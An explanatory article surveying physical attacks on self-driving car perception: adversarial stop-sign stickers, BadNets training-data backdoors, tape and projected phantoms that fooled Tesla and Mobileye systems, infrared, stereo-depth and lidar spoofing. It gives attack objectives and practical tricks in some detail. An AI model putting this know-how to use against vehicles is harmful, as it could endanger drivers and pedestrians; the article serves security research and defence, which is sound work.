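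### Did the stickers fool a detector?

The researchers had cropped each picture by hand, a job that a car leaves to its detector. Lu and others at the University of Illinois had already reported, in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017), that they struggled to make a printed stop sign that fooled a detector. They then ran two widely used detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the photographs and videos from the RP2 tests. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) reports that both detectors found the stop sign in every photograph, and that in the videos they found the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones.

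Their main explanation was the cropping. Both RP2 classifiers worked on pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. In the imaginary camera above, a stop sign is wider than 32 pixels at any distance up to about 130 feet. Cropped to the edges of the sign and shrunk to 32 pixels, a head-on view from 5 feet looks nearly the same as one from 40 feet. The cropping and shrinking therefore removed much of the variation in distance that the attack was supposed to survive.

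A detector has to draw its own box around the sign, and it does so inaccurately. A common standard counts a box as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half the total area the two cover. A box of the right size can be off by a third of the sign's width and still count as correct. The pattern therefore has to work wherever it lands within the box. A detector may also use the sign's surroundings, which close cropping removes. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical object that fooled a detector, not that detectors were immune.

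Their criticism of the RP2 tests was sound, but their own test was weaker evidence that detectors resist attack than it looks. Eykholt and colleagues had designed the stickers for LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, so running them on YOLO tested whether the attack transferred to a very different model. An attacker who wanted to fool YOLO would design the stickers for YOLO. The detectors also could not make the error that made RP2 famous, because they had no label for a speed limit sign. They had been trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with 80 kinds of object, and stop signs are the only traffic signs that a COCO-trained YOLO can detect, according to the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2023).

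### Attacks designed for detectors

By December 2017, three of the four Illinois researchers, Lu, Sibai and Fabry, had fooled both detectors themselves, although they needed large changes to the sign (*Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, 2017). The RP2 group replied that month with *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017). In its video, YOLO detected a stickered stop sign only when the camera was close, which would probably be too late for a car to brake.

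The full method came the next year from Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*. The version of YOLO they attacked divides the picture into a grid of 19 by 19 cells and proposes five boxes for each cell, or 1,805 boxes in all. To hide a sign, the attacker has to push the stop sign score below the detection threshold in every one of them. The researchers therefore replaced the classifier's loss with the highest stop sign score anywhere in the picture:

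$$J_d=\max_{s,b}\,P(s,b,\text{stop sign})$$

Here $s$ is a cell, $b$ is one of its boxes, and $P$ is the score for that box. If the highest score is below the threshold, so are all the others. The search also moved and rotated the sign at random, because early patterns stopped working when the sign moved within the picture. A penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels gave smoother patterns, which worked from further away.

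The researchers filmed the altered signs while moving towards them from 30 feet away, then ran the same videos through Faster R-CNN, which they had not used in the search. The table gives the share of frames in which each detector found no stop sign.

| Alteration and setting | YOLO v2 (white-box) | Faster R-CNN (transfer) |
|---|---|---|
| Poster, indoors | 85.6% | 85.9% |
| Poster, outdoors | 72.5% | 40.2% |
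| Two stickers, indoors | 85.0% | 58.9% |
| Two stickers, outdoors | 63.5% | 18.9% |

These results are evidence against the claim that nobody could fool a detector with a physical object, but they are not directly comparable with the 2017 figures. The count includes every frame without a detection, even if the detector might also have missed an unaltered sign in the same place. The Faster R-CNN software also reported only objects with a confidence of at least 80%, which makes an object easier to hide.

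It is also unclear what these percentages would mean for a car. With the stickers outdoors, YOLO found the sign in 84 of 230 frames. Software that goes by the majority of frames would miss the sign, but a tracker that keeps an object after a few detections would probably register it. The videos also begin past the point where a car at 30 mph should have detected the sign, since it needs about 45 feet of hard braking to stop.

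Making a detector miss a stop sign is a different error from making it read the sign as a speed limit sign, and a vandal can cause the first by knocking the sign over. In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) made a detector give a stop sign a label they had chosen. They attacked Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies each one. The attack has to change the label in all the regions that cover the sign, so it minimises the average loss over them. Between the two stages, the detector discards overlapping regions, and an attacker can't calculate a gradient through that step. At each step of the search, Chen and colleagues therefore ran the first stage normally, treated the surviving regions as fixed, and calculated the gradient for the second stage alone.

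The researchers altered only the red part of the sign so that people could still read the white lettering. In an indoor test at distances of 5 to 40 feet and angles of up to 60 degrees, the strongest version made the detector label the sign as a person 87% of the time. They also filmed printed signs from a moving car and reported that the signs fooled the detector there too. They again had to choose a target from COCO's labels, which include "person" but no speed limit sign.

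Detectors that have learned several kinds of traffic sign can mistake one for another, the same kind of error as in the original RP2 tests. The stop sign experiments of 2017 and 2018 could not have produced this error in a detector. *Adversarial Sticker* (2021) describes an attack on a YOLO detector for Chinese road signs. On edited images, a small sticker lowered the detector's mean average precision, a standard score with a maximum of 1, from 0.82 to 0.23. With real stickers, the detector read a 100 km/h speed limit as 40 or 30, and a sign for motor vehicles only as a pedestrian crossing.

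### A sticker that the model has learned to obey

An attacker can also make a model read a stop sign as a speed limit sign by tampering with its training, which requires no carefully calculated pattern. In *BadNets* (2017), the tampered model works normally until a particular sticker appears on the sign. Security researchers call this hidden behaviour a backdoor and the sticker its trigger. Backdoors threaten anyone who pays another company to train a model or downloads a finished one.

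The attacker copies some of the training images, pastes the trigger onto each copy and changes the label. Training then lowers the loss on both sets of images together:

$$\min_\theta\;\sum_{(x,y)\in D}L(\theta,x,y)\;+\sum_{x\in D'}L\big(\theta,\tau(x),t\big)$$

$D$ is the ordinary training data, $D'$ is the set of images the attacker copied, $\tau$ is the operation that pastes on the trigger, and $t$ is the attacker's label. The easiest way for the network to do well on both sums is to learn the ordinary signs and also learn that a stop sign with the trigger counts as a speed limit sign. The network learns the backdoor through the same process as everything else it learns, so the backdoor, unlike adversarial examples, doesn't depend on the network being fragile.

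The researchers tested this on a Faster R-CNN detector they had trained on 8,612 pictures of US roads to recognise stop, speed limit and warning signs. They tried three triggers, each about the size of a Post-it note, placed at the bottom of the sign.

| Trigger | Stop signs with trigger read as speed limit | Accuracy on all unaltered signs | Accuracy on unaltered speed limit signs |
|---|---|---|---|
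| None (honest training) | – | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| Yellow square | 90.3% | 89.3% | 82.9% |
| Picture of a bomb | 94.2% | 87.1% | 76.3% |
| Picture of a flower | 93.7% | 90.2% | 84.7% |

They also stuck an ordinary yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model with the yellow-square backdoor classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. This test used only one photograph, but the attack is easier to carry out physically than RP2 because the trigger is a large, plain shape that any camera can pick up.

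A buyer who checked only the overall accuracy would have little reason to suspect anything. But accuracy on speed limit signs fell by 12 percentage points with the bomb trigger, so a buyer with an untampered model for comparison might have noticed. In a simpler test on handwritten digits, the trigger was one bright pixel in a corner. It produced the attacker's label at least 99.9% of the time, while the error on ordinary digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

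Retraining the model for a new task did not remove the backdoor, though the attacker could not choose which mistakes it caused. The researchers took a US model whose trigger caused random errors and retrained its final layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The new model labelled 74.9% of unaltered signs correctly, slightly more than an honestly trained equivalent, but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger. When the attacker had first made the parts of the network that responded to the trigger 20 times stronger, accuracy with the trigger fell to 45.1%, but accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 68.3%.

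Planting a backdoor requires access to the model or its training data, which someone who can only alter a physical sign doesn't have. In 2017 that access was not always well guarded. *BadNets* examined a popular online library of image models and found 22 entries without a checksum, a code that lets users verify that a file is unchanged. For one widely used model, the checksum didn't match the file, and none of the 24 user comments mentioned the mismatch.

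### Printed attacks in 2025

Researchers have since concentrated on making attacks less conspicuous and more likely to transfer. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, put the pattern around the edge of the sign, leaving the number or symbol uncovered. The pattern takes up less than 10% of the picture on average, and the search penalises colours and textures that stand out from the sign. The attack is untargeted, so it only lowers the score of the correct label.

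On image files, the attack succeeded 80% to 92% of the time against four classifiers of Chinese signs. For the physical test, the researchers printed patterns they had made for one classifier, photographed them and cropped the pictures. That classifier misread 78.3% of the pictures, and the other three misread between 43.3% and 51.7%. The researchers had picked the patterns that transferred best on image files, so a typical pattern would probably do worse. They also printed on A4 paper and photographed it from only 0.5 to 1.5 metres away. If a printed sign was 20 cm wide, it would look as large from 1.5 metres as a full-size stop sign does from about 19 feet. Even over this short range, the success rate fell as the distance increased. Eight years after RP2, this test still uses cropped pictures and a classifier, so it doesn't answer Lu and colleagues' objection.

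*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an appearing attack that does target complete detectors. The attacker leaves real signs unaltered and makes a poster that people see as a logo or street art but a detector identifies as a traffic sign. To make the poster, the attacker prompts a text-to-image model for a picture with the shape and colours of a stop sign but with, say, a painted ghost in place of the word. The attack then adjusts the model's inputs to raise the detector's stop sign score, while a second term in the loss keeps the picture close to the description of the ghost. Like earlier attacks, it also pastes the picture into street scenes at random positions so that the poster works from different viewpoints.

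Ma and colleagues printed the posters at 60 by 60 cm and filmed them outdoors from up to 30 metres away, in sunshine, under cloud and at night. The detector reported the chosen sign in 83.3% of frames on average across the two target signs and three lighting conditions. Posters designed to be read as a 5 km/h speed limit worked in at least 96.6% of frames in all three conditions. Posters designed to be read as a stop sign worked in 85.4% of frames in sunshine, 74.7% under cloud and 47.8% at night.

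The attack also worked well on detectors it wasn't designed for. The researchers designed the stop sign poster for YOLO v5, but six other detectors also reported a stop sign in 64% to 100% of frames filmed in sunshine from straight ahead. An older attack that adjusts individual pixels fooled the detector it was designed for in 98.6% of simulated scenes, but fooled seven others in at most 20.4%. Results in simulation and on the road can differ. DETR, one of the six detectors, reported a stop sign in 99% of the outdoor frames but in only 42% of the simulated scenes, which also varied the size and angle of the poster. Ma and colleagues report that the attack also worked on two production cars whose models they could not inspect.

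## Tests of attacks on production cars

Most researchers test their attacks on detectors they have downloaded or trained themselves. In a production car, meaning one sold to the public, the attacker usually knows nothing about the detector, and its output passes through other software and often a human driver before it affects how the car drives. Researchers therefore distinguish model-level success, the share of camera frames that the detector gets wrong, from system-level success, the share of drives in which the car does the wrong thing. For example, the car might pass a stop sign without braking or show a false speed limit on the dashboard.

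### Road stickers and a strip of tape

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes attacks on a Tesla's cameras. The lab had already broken into the car's Autopilot computer through ordinary software flaws, so its researchers could feed it images and read its outputs.

The researchers first attacked the windscreen wipers, which a neural network switched on when a camera image looked wet. Each query to the car took at least a second. At that rate, estimating a single gradient one pixel value at a time would take 1.7 hours even for a tiny CIFAR-10 image, so they used a cruder search that moved 50 random noise patterns towards the best ones found so far. This raised the network's wetness score for one image from 0.01 to 0.82, with hardly any visible change to the image. In a physical test, they showed a pattern on a television in front of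 the windscreen, and the wipers came on. Tesla replied that drivers would never face this situation and that it was not a safety issue.

Tencent Keen Security Lab's attacks on lane detection were more serious. The lab could hide a lane line from the car only with patches so conspicuous that a driver would probably notice them, but creating a false lane was much easier. The researchers put a few small stickers on the ground at an intersection, and the car, which was steering itself, followed them into the lane for oncoming traffic.

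Tesla answered that this was "not a real-world concern", because a driver can take over at any time and should always be ready to. That defence depends on the driver having enough time to react. Takami Sato and colleagues later found that patches on a road surface could make an automatic lane-centring system leave its lane before a driver could react, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026).

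A test reported in McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) came closer to the stop sign case. Researchers at the security company designed stickers that made their own webcam-based classifier misread a 35 mph sign. When they tried the stickers on two 2016 Teslas, which read speed limits with Mobileye cameras, the cameras read the limit as 85. The researchers then removed stickers until only a strip of black tape about 5 cm long was left, extending the middle bar of the 3, and the cameras still read 85. The production camera was easier to fool than the webcam classifier, which had needed four stickers in exact positions. The tape also makes a 3 look more like an 8, so a person could think of this attack without calculating a gradient.

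The misreading affected the car's speed. These Teslas could set their cruise control to the limit the camera had just read, and when the driver double-tapped the control lever, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph. McAfee's driver braked well before the car reached that speed. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* reported that both cars sped up by 50 mph, but that is the difference between the actual limit and the misread one, not the increase in the test.

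Mobileye responded that the altered sign could also fool a person, and that it had designed the camera to assist a driver, not to drive the car. According to MIT Technology Review, Tesla acknowledged the findings but said it would not fix the problem in that generation of hardware. McAfee could not fool a newer Mobileye camera in a 2020 car, though its testing was limited. Tesla's newest cars at the time did not appear to read signs. Beene (2020) reported in *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1* that McAfee saw no serious risk to motorists. Steve Povolny, who led the research team, thought it unlikely that anyone would use such an attack before cars were truly autonomous.

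### From missed frames to missed stops

These demonstrations showed that an altered road or sign could change what a car did, but they used attacks tailored to one system. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether the stop sign attacks in the research literature would make a car run a stop sign. They used RP2, the sticker method from 2017, and two later hiding attacks, SIB and FTE.

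The researchers printed full-size altered signs, placed them at the roadside and filmed them from 45 metres down to 4 metres. For each stretch of the approach, they measured how often a detector found the sign. In a driving simulator, they then deleted stop sign detections at random to match the rates they had measured. A tracker, a planner and a speed controller, based partly on software from real driving systems, used the remaining detections to drive the simulated car.

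The attacks made the detectors miss the sign in 45% of frames on average, and in up to 71.2%. The simulated car still stopped in every run, with ten runs per attack at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph, because the tracker always registered the sign before the car had to start braking. At 30 mph, braking takes about 15 metres. The SIB attack hid the sign from one detector in 53.1% of frames overall, but at 15 to 20 metres the detector still found it in 90.4% of frames.

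Distant frames also inflate the model-level figures. The 71.2% figure for RP2 is the share of frames in which YOLO v2 missed the altered sign, averaged over nine stretches of road. YOLO v2 could not detect even an unaltered sign from more than 20 metres away. Its miss rate for the unaltered sign, averaged the same way, was 66.4%, so the stickers added less than 5 percentage points.

The simulation may have favored the car because it deleted each detection independently. Real misses tend to come in runs, and a long run gives a tracker time to drop the sign. Hiding attacks can still be dangerous. Wang and colleagues found that earlier attackers had designed their patterns for an unrealistic mix of sign sizes and had ignored how a car brakes. When the team corrected both mistakes, the share of runs in which the car violated the stop sign rose by about 70%, presumably meaning percentage points,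 since the original attacks had caused no violations.

### Four cars on a rooftop

The same group then tested the three attacks on real cars. For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues borrowed or rented four models from 2023 and 2024. They presented their results at NDSS, a security conference, in February 2025. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, they did not identify the four models, but said they were among these five: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

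The researchers could not inspect the cars' software, so they designed each attack on two substitute models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits and one recognised both, so there were five functions to attack. The researchers tested three attacks from each substitute against each function, and drove past the sign three times for each of the 30 combinations.

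The tests took place in bright sun on the roof of a car park, where the speed limit was 5 mph. Each drive started about 50 metres from the sign. An attack succeeded if the dashboard did not show the sign when the driver needed it, which was before the car passed a stop sign or as it passed a 25 mph sign. The timing differed because these cars show a new speed limit only once it applies. With unaltered signs, every car showed the right sign on every drive.

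| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% (average) | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

Two combinations worked, each on all three drives. Both hid the stop sign from the car that recognised both stop signs and speed limit signs, but neither attack hid a speed limit sign from that car. The other 28 combinations failed on every drive.

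Success on research models poorly predicted success on production cars. RP2 had the lowest transfer rate in the original papers, 18.9%, measured in the outdoor sticker test on Faster R-CNN, yet one version of it fooled a production car every time. FTE had the highest rate, and its inventors had reported fooling an unnamed commercial car, but it failed on all four cars here. The overall success rate fell from 51.6% in the original papers to 6.67% in this test, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the original papers mostly counted frames, while this test counted drives.

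Poor copies of the attacks probably do not explain the failures. None of the inventors had published their code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt all three attacks and checked them under the original conditions. Their version of RP2 succeeded in 60.5% of frames, compared with 63.5% for the original. Their version of SIB did better than the original, and their version of FTE did equally well. The cars also could not have looked up the signs on a map, because the researchers had put the signs on the roof temporarily.

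Three drives per combination is a small number, since an attack that worked on half of all drives would fail all three one time in eight. Thirty drives per combination would have taken at least ten hours, and the light would have changed during that time. The researchers estimated that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023. This seems high, because it counts every car sold by all five brands, including the one they did not test, and models from one brand do not necessarily share camera software.

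### Signs that the car remembers

While investigating the failures, Wang and colleagues found that most of the cars stored signs by location. They parked each car, showed it a roadside sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign, and waited for up to a minute. Then they drove past the place where the sign had been. In every trial, three of the four cars behaved as if the sign were still there. A tracker typically drops an object within about three seconds, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position. The researchers call this spatial memorization.

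With such a memory, a hiding attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign, because one detection is enough to store it. A false sign has to work only once. Suppose that a car has $m$ separate chances to detect a sign, and that the attack works at each with probability $x$. If the chances are independent, then

$$P(\text{real sign stays hidden})=x^m$$

$$P(\text{false sign appears})=1-(1-x)^m$$

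A hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each of ten chances has an overall success rate of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A false sign that works only 10% of the time at each chance has an overall success rate of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The hiding attack's success rate on single frames is nine times the false sign's, but the false sign succeeds on nearly twice as many drives.

Independence is a strong assumption, because neighbouring frames look alike and a pattern that fails in one will often fail in the next. If every chance on a given drive had the same outcome, the success rates would stay at 90% and 10%. The rates for real cars probably fall between these and the rates under independence.

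Wang and colleagues also allowed for the fact that an attack's success changes with distance. If the car can first detect the sign from a distance $d$, drives at speed $v$ and needs a time $t$ to memorise a sign, then it has $m=d/(vt)$ chances. They split the approach into $n$ equal stretches and let $f_i$ be the attack's success rate in stretch $i$. The estimated chance of keeping the sign hidden is then

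$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,m/n}$$

Because the rates multiply, a low rate over one stretch of the approach can make the whole attack likely to fail. RP2 hid a stop sign from YOLO v2 in 99.9% of frames between 20 and 25 metres away, but in only 10.0% between 5 and 10 metres. Its average over the whole approach was 56.8%, but its estimated system-level success was only 6.6%. The two figures were 47.5% and 5.2% for FTE, and 87.1% and 45.1% for SIB. These were white-box attacks, so system-level success was lower than the average even with full knowledge of the detector.

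SIB also has an appearing version, which creates a false stop sign instead of hiding a real one. In the white-box test, the hiding version succeeded about three times as often per frame, but its estimated success rate at the system level was 45.1%, compared with 87.6% for the appearing version. When the researchers ran the attacks on six other models, the estimates were 12.4% for hiding and 64.2% for appearing.

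The formula counts an attack as failed if the car detects the sign at any point before passing it. That makes sense for a dashboard display, but it is too strict a test of attacks on a car that has to brake. RP2 failed mostly at close range, and a car that first detects a stop sign from 8 metres away at 30 mph cannot stop in time.

Spatial memory cannot fully explain the rooftop results either. The car without it still showed the stop sign on all 18 drives with altered signs, while the car that the attacks fooled had spatial memory. The patterns must have failed on most of the cars partly because the cars' detectors differed from the substitutes, and spatial memory then made partial success useless. The researchers describe memory only as one potential major factor.

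### False signs on real dashboards

If a car's memory of signs makes false signs more effective, they should work well on production cars, and Ma and colleagues found in 2025 that they did. Their posters, which look like street art to people, made two cars from leading brands display false signs, one a 5 km/h speed limit and the other "Children Crossing". The researchers placed the posters in front of the car or off to one side and drove past ten times in each arrangement, while someone in the back seat watched the displays. Between drives, they moved the car away and made sure that the false sign was no longer in its memory, so that a remembered sign wouldn't count as a new success. The false sign appeared on 97% of drives.

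The displays don't show whether either car would have slowed down. Ma and colleagues tested braking only in simulation, where the car stopped unnecessarily in all ten runs for a poster that a detector reads as a stop sign. Three sets of posters made with older methods never made it stop, although a detector recognised some of them at close range. In an outdoor test, SIB's false sign worked only within about 15 metres, which the researchers consider too late to affect the car's decision. A single detection can therefore put a false sign on the dashboard, but the car must detect the sign early to brake for it.

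### Normal speeds, misread signs and driverless cars

The 5 mph limit on the rooftop may have made hiding attacks look weaker than they would be on a road, because a slower car has more chances to detect a sign. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph but only about 3 seconds at 35 mph. If it needs one second to memorise a sign, it has 22 chances at 5 mph and 3 at 35 mph. Under the independence assumption, a hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each chance succeeds on 10% of drives at 5 mph and 73% at 35 mph. Higher speed also has effects that the formula leaves out, such as motion blur, which could help or hinder the attacker.

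The rooftop tests didn't include the best-known attack, in which a car reads a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Wang and colleagues left such misclassification attacks for later work because their effect depends on how a car handles successive readings of the same sign, which the team had not measured. If the car keeps the first reading, the attack has to work from far away. If a later reading replaces an earlier one, an attack on a speed limit sign has to work at close range. With a stop sign, a driver might see the right and wrong signs alternately or both at once. McAfee's tape had already made production cars misclassify a sign by 2019, but it only changed one speed limit to another, and the cars used hardware from 2016.

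Newer attacks that try to control a whole journey are still some way from being demonstrated on production cars. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), the attacker drives in front of a self-driving car and displays a series of patterns that steer it towards a destination the attacker chooses. The attack worked on 34 of 39 simulated routes. The physical test used a DonkeyCar, a small experimental vehicle with far simpler software than a production car.

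None of these tests used a driverless taxi. Tesla and Mobileye could both say that a human driver was supposed to catch the mistake, but a driverless taxi has no driver. Its operator usually gives it more sensors and a detailed map, which may catch errors that a camera alone would miss. Outsiders also can't easily buy or rent such a car and drive it past altered signs on a rooftop, as Wang and colleagues did. This makes it harder for attackers to practise, but also for independent researchers to find out whether the attacks would work.

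## Attacks by light, laser and written instructions

An attacker can mislead a self-driving car without physically altering a sign. Cameras record any light that reaches them, lidar measures distance by timing pulses of light, and some newer driving models read text and act on it. Attackers can exploit all three from a distance, and many of these attacks leave no trace once the lamp is off or the poster is gone.

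### Phantom objects

A camera image has no depth, so a stop sign on a screen can produce nearly the same pixels as a metal one. A detector that works on single images has little other information to tell them apart. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues called such depthless images phantoms and tested them on two commercial driver-assistance systems, the Mobileye 630 and Tesla's Autopilot (in two hardware generations of the Model X). When they inserted a stop sign into an advert on a digital billboard for 125 milliseconds, Autopilot stopped the car in the middle of the road.

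A camera running at 30 frames a second captures three or four frames in that time, and a driver could easily miss the sign. A tracker that waited for half a second of detections would filter out such a brief phantom, but it would also react half a second later to real obstacles. A car at 30 mph travels almost 7 metres in that half second. An earlier version of *Phantom of the ADAS*, from January 2020, reports that phantoms could also make a car steer into the oncoming lane.

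Nassi and colleagues knew of no phantom attack outside research at the time, and thought the risk of being identified had deterred attackers. A billboard reduces that risk because the attacker doesn't have to stand at the roadside. But a phantom needs a screen or a suitable surface, and daylight washes out a projected image.

Attackers can also shine light on a real sign. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) reviews several ways of doing this. In one experiment, researchers used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and a classifier read it as 80. In another, they made patches that look harmless by day but reflect a car's headlights at night. A third attack exploits the fact that most camera sensors read an image one row at a time. A lamp that flickers too fast for people to notice is on for some rows and off for others,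 which leaves stripes across the sign in the picture.

### Infrared light that drivers cannot see

People see light with wavelengths of up to about 760 nanometres, while typical camera sensors respond up to about 1,000. The sensor records the light between these limits, called near-infrared, as red, purple or magenta, so it can change the camera's picture of a sign while the sign looks normal to the driver. A filter in front of the sensor would block this light, but according to Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, many carmakers leave it out because it costs money and makes the camera worse in the dark.

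Earlier infrared attacks used laser spots, which could make a classifier give a wrong label but not a particular one. Zimmer and colleagues instead projected a calculated pattern onto the sign. They modelled the effect of the infrared light on each colour channel $c$ of the picture as

$$\mathrm{IR}_c=\mathrm{VIS}_c+\rho_c\,\mathrm{VIS}_r$$

Here $\mathrm{VIS}_c$ is the channel's value in ordinary light, $\mathrm{VIS}_r$ is the red channel's value, and $\rho_c$ is the strength of the infrared effect, which is greatest for red. The lamp's power is fixed, so $\rho_c$ shrinks as the surroundings get brighter. On image files of German stop signs, the attack produced the chosen speed limit 76% of the time in near-darkness and about 70% of the time at 2,000 lux. It did worse in brighter light, and direct sunlight can reach 100,000 lux.

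The researchers ran the outdoor test in a car park at about 1,000 lux, the brightness of an overcast day. They drove towards the sign from 30 metres away and cropped each video frame to the sign. The classifier labelled the stop sign as a speed limit in 96.3% of frames at 10 km/h and 84.5% at 30 km/h. RP2 became famous for causing the same error, but this attack did so without touching the sign. Like the RP2 tests, this one left out the detector. The researchers also chose a camera without an infrared filter and assumed that the car had no other source of information about the speed limit.

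Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026), in *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, wanted an attack that could be switched on for one particular car. They put a small rotating display with infrared lights in front of the sign. The lights trace out a shape as they turn, and the camera records the whole shape only if its exposure lasts for at least one rotation:

$$t_{\mathrm{exp}}\ge \frac{1}{f_{\mathrm{rot}}}$$

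Here $t_{\mathrm{exp}}$ is the exposure time and $f_{\mathrm{rot}}$ is the number of rotations per second. The attack works only in dim light because cameras use exposures too short for it in bright daylight. With the lights off, the classifiers read nearly all the signs correctly, even though the display was still turning in front of them.

The researchers tested twelve models at distances of 5 to 20 metres. They had used two of the models to choose the display's position, and one of those two misread the stop sign in at least 99.7% of frames at every distance. Most of the other ten read it correctly at 5 metres but misread it at 15 and 20. At 30 mph, a correct reading at 5 metres comes too late for the car to stop. Faster R-CNN, one of the two detectors tested, was much harder to fool. It missed the sign only at 20 metres, and only with one of the two shapes.

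Kühr and colleagues also drove towards a 30 km/h sign five times in an indoor car park, at no more than 10 km/h. The models misread between 23% and 98% of frames, depending on the model and the drive. An attacker can't choose which wrong label the model gives, and the most common one in the stationary tests was a sign that bans vehicles. When the researchers added an infrared filter to the camera, the two main models went from misreading every image to misreading none. They did not test a commercial vehicle, and the risk to cars on the road depends heavily on how many lack the filter.

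Thermal cameras have a similar weakness. The University of Florida's *Thermal cameras used in drones and robots can be tricked by heat* (2026) reports that heat sources in the surroundings can make these cameras miss real obstacles or detect ones that aren't there.

### Stripes that upset depth estimates

Some cars and robots estimate distance with two cameras mounted side by side. A nearby object appears in a different position in each image, and the gap between the two positions, called the disparity, shrinks as the object gets further away. If $f$ is the focal length in pixels, $b$ the distance between the cameras and $d$ the disparity in pixels, then the depth is

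$$Z=\frac{fb}{d}$$

To find the disparity, the software takes a small area around a pixel in the left image and looks for the best match in the right one. *DepthVanish* (2025) writes this as a search for the shift with the lowest matching cost, $C(x,d)$. A pattern that repeats every $s$ pixels creates a problem because it matches itself again after each repeat:

$$C(x,d)\approx C(x,d+ns)\quad\text{for every whole number } n$$

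*Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) describes a spacing of 0.3 metres between cameras as common in driving systems. With that spacing and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an object 20 metres away has a disparity of 15 pixels. If the object has stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, disparities of 10, 20 and 25 pixels match almost equally well, which would put it 30, 15 or 12 metres away. A small difference in brightness may decide which disparity the software chooses.

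The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (September 2026) described tests of this effect on several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models, all of which were vulnerable. In one test, researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The system behind the vehicle judged part of it to be closer than it was, by enough to trigger automatic braking. The announcement gives no error sizes or success rates. Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, said the error can also occur without an attacker, because fences and other regularly spaced objects produce the same kind of pattern.

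Repetition alone doesn't always fool depth estimation. *DepthVanish* reports that a small patch with a plain repeated pattern, placed 7 metres away, was estimated to be 7.1 metres away, so its attack uses a more structured design. The Florida researchers found that a small pattern can be enough if it is in the right place. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) covers a whole vehicle with a calculated texture that makes its estimated depth blend into the background. In tests, this made a complete driving system miss obstacles and plan faulty routes.

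Attackers can also interfere with the cameras. *DoubleStar* (2022) used lens flare to create false depth from far away. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) describes a commercial stereo camera with a scratch on one of its two lenses. Where the scratch left a streak of light in the picture, the camera reported that a surface 21 metres away was about 2 metres away. The clean lens did not prevent the error, because the camera calculates depth by comparing the images from both lenses. Unlike the other attacks in this group, scratching a lens requires access to the car.

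### False and missing lidar points

Lidar measures distance directly. It sends out a short laser pulse, waits for the reflection and calculates the distance from the delay:

$$r=\frac{ct}{2}$$

Here $c$ is the speed of light, $t$ is the delay, and the factor of 2 accounts for the round trip. Each metre of distance adds about 6.7 nanoseconds. A reflection from a car 40 metres ahead arrives after about 267 nanoseconds. If a pulse from an attacker's laser arrives after 67 nanoseconds and the lidar accepts it as a reflection, the lidar records a point 10 metres away. The detector can classify enough such points, in the right arrangement, as an obstacle.

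Points can also go missing when an attacker's light drowns out or displaces the genuine reflection, or when an object's shape sends most of the pulse in another direction. With too few points left, the detector may not report the object. Added and missing points correspond to the appearing and hiding attacks on cameras.

A laser attack is much harder on a moving car than on a parked one because the light has to keep hitting a small sensor. Many lidars take about a tenth of a second to scan their surroundings, and a car at 60 km/h moves 1.7 metres in that time. Takami Sato and colleagues, who had earlier attacked lane centring with patches on the road, published a study of lidar attacks at high speed and long distance in 2025.

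Unlike a laser, a physical object does not have to be aimed. Gupta and Passerone describe an experiment in which lidar models identified 3D-printed polyhedrons as vehicles. In another study they review, researchers designed a single object that caused errors in seven models across three collections of scenes, although they could see only each model's final output. Such an object is easier to deploy than a laser, but it has to stay on or beside the road, where someone can find it.

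### Fooling camera and lidar together

Cars with several sensors usually combine their readings, a technique called sensor fusion. This works very well against unrelated faults. If a camera and a lidar each miss one obstacle in 1,000, and their errors are independent, they both miss only one in a million. An attacker can remove that independence by designing an object to fool both sensors.

In 2021, Cao and colleagues used a 3D-printed object to fool camera and laser detectors at the same time, according to Gupta and Passerone. An object's shape determines both how it looks to a camera and where it reflects laser pulses, so an attacker can repeatedly adjust the shape, test it against both detectors, and keep the changes that make it harder to detect. Software that uses each sensor to correct the other then receives the same wrong result from both.

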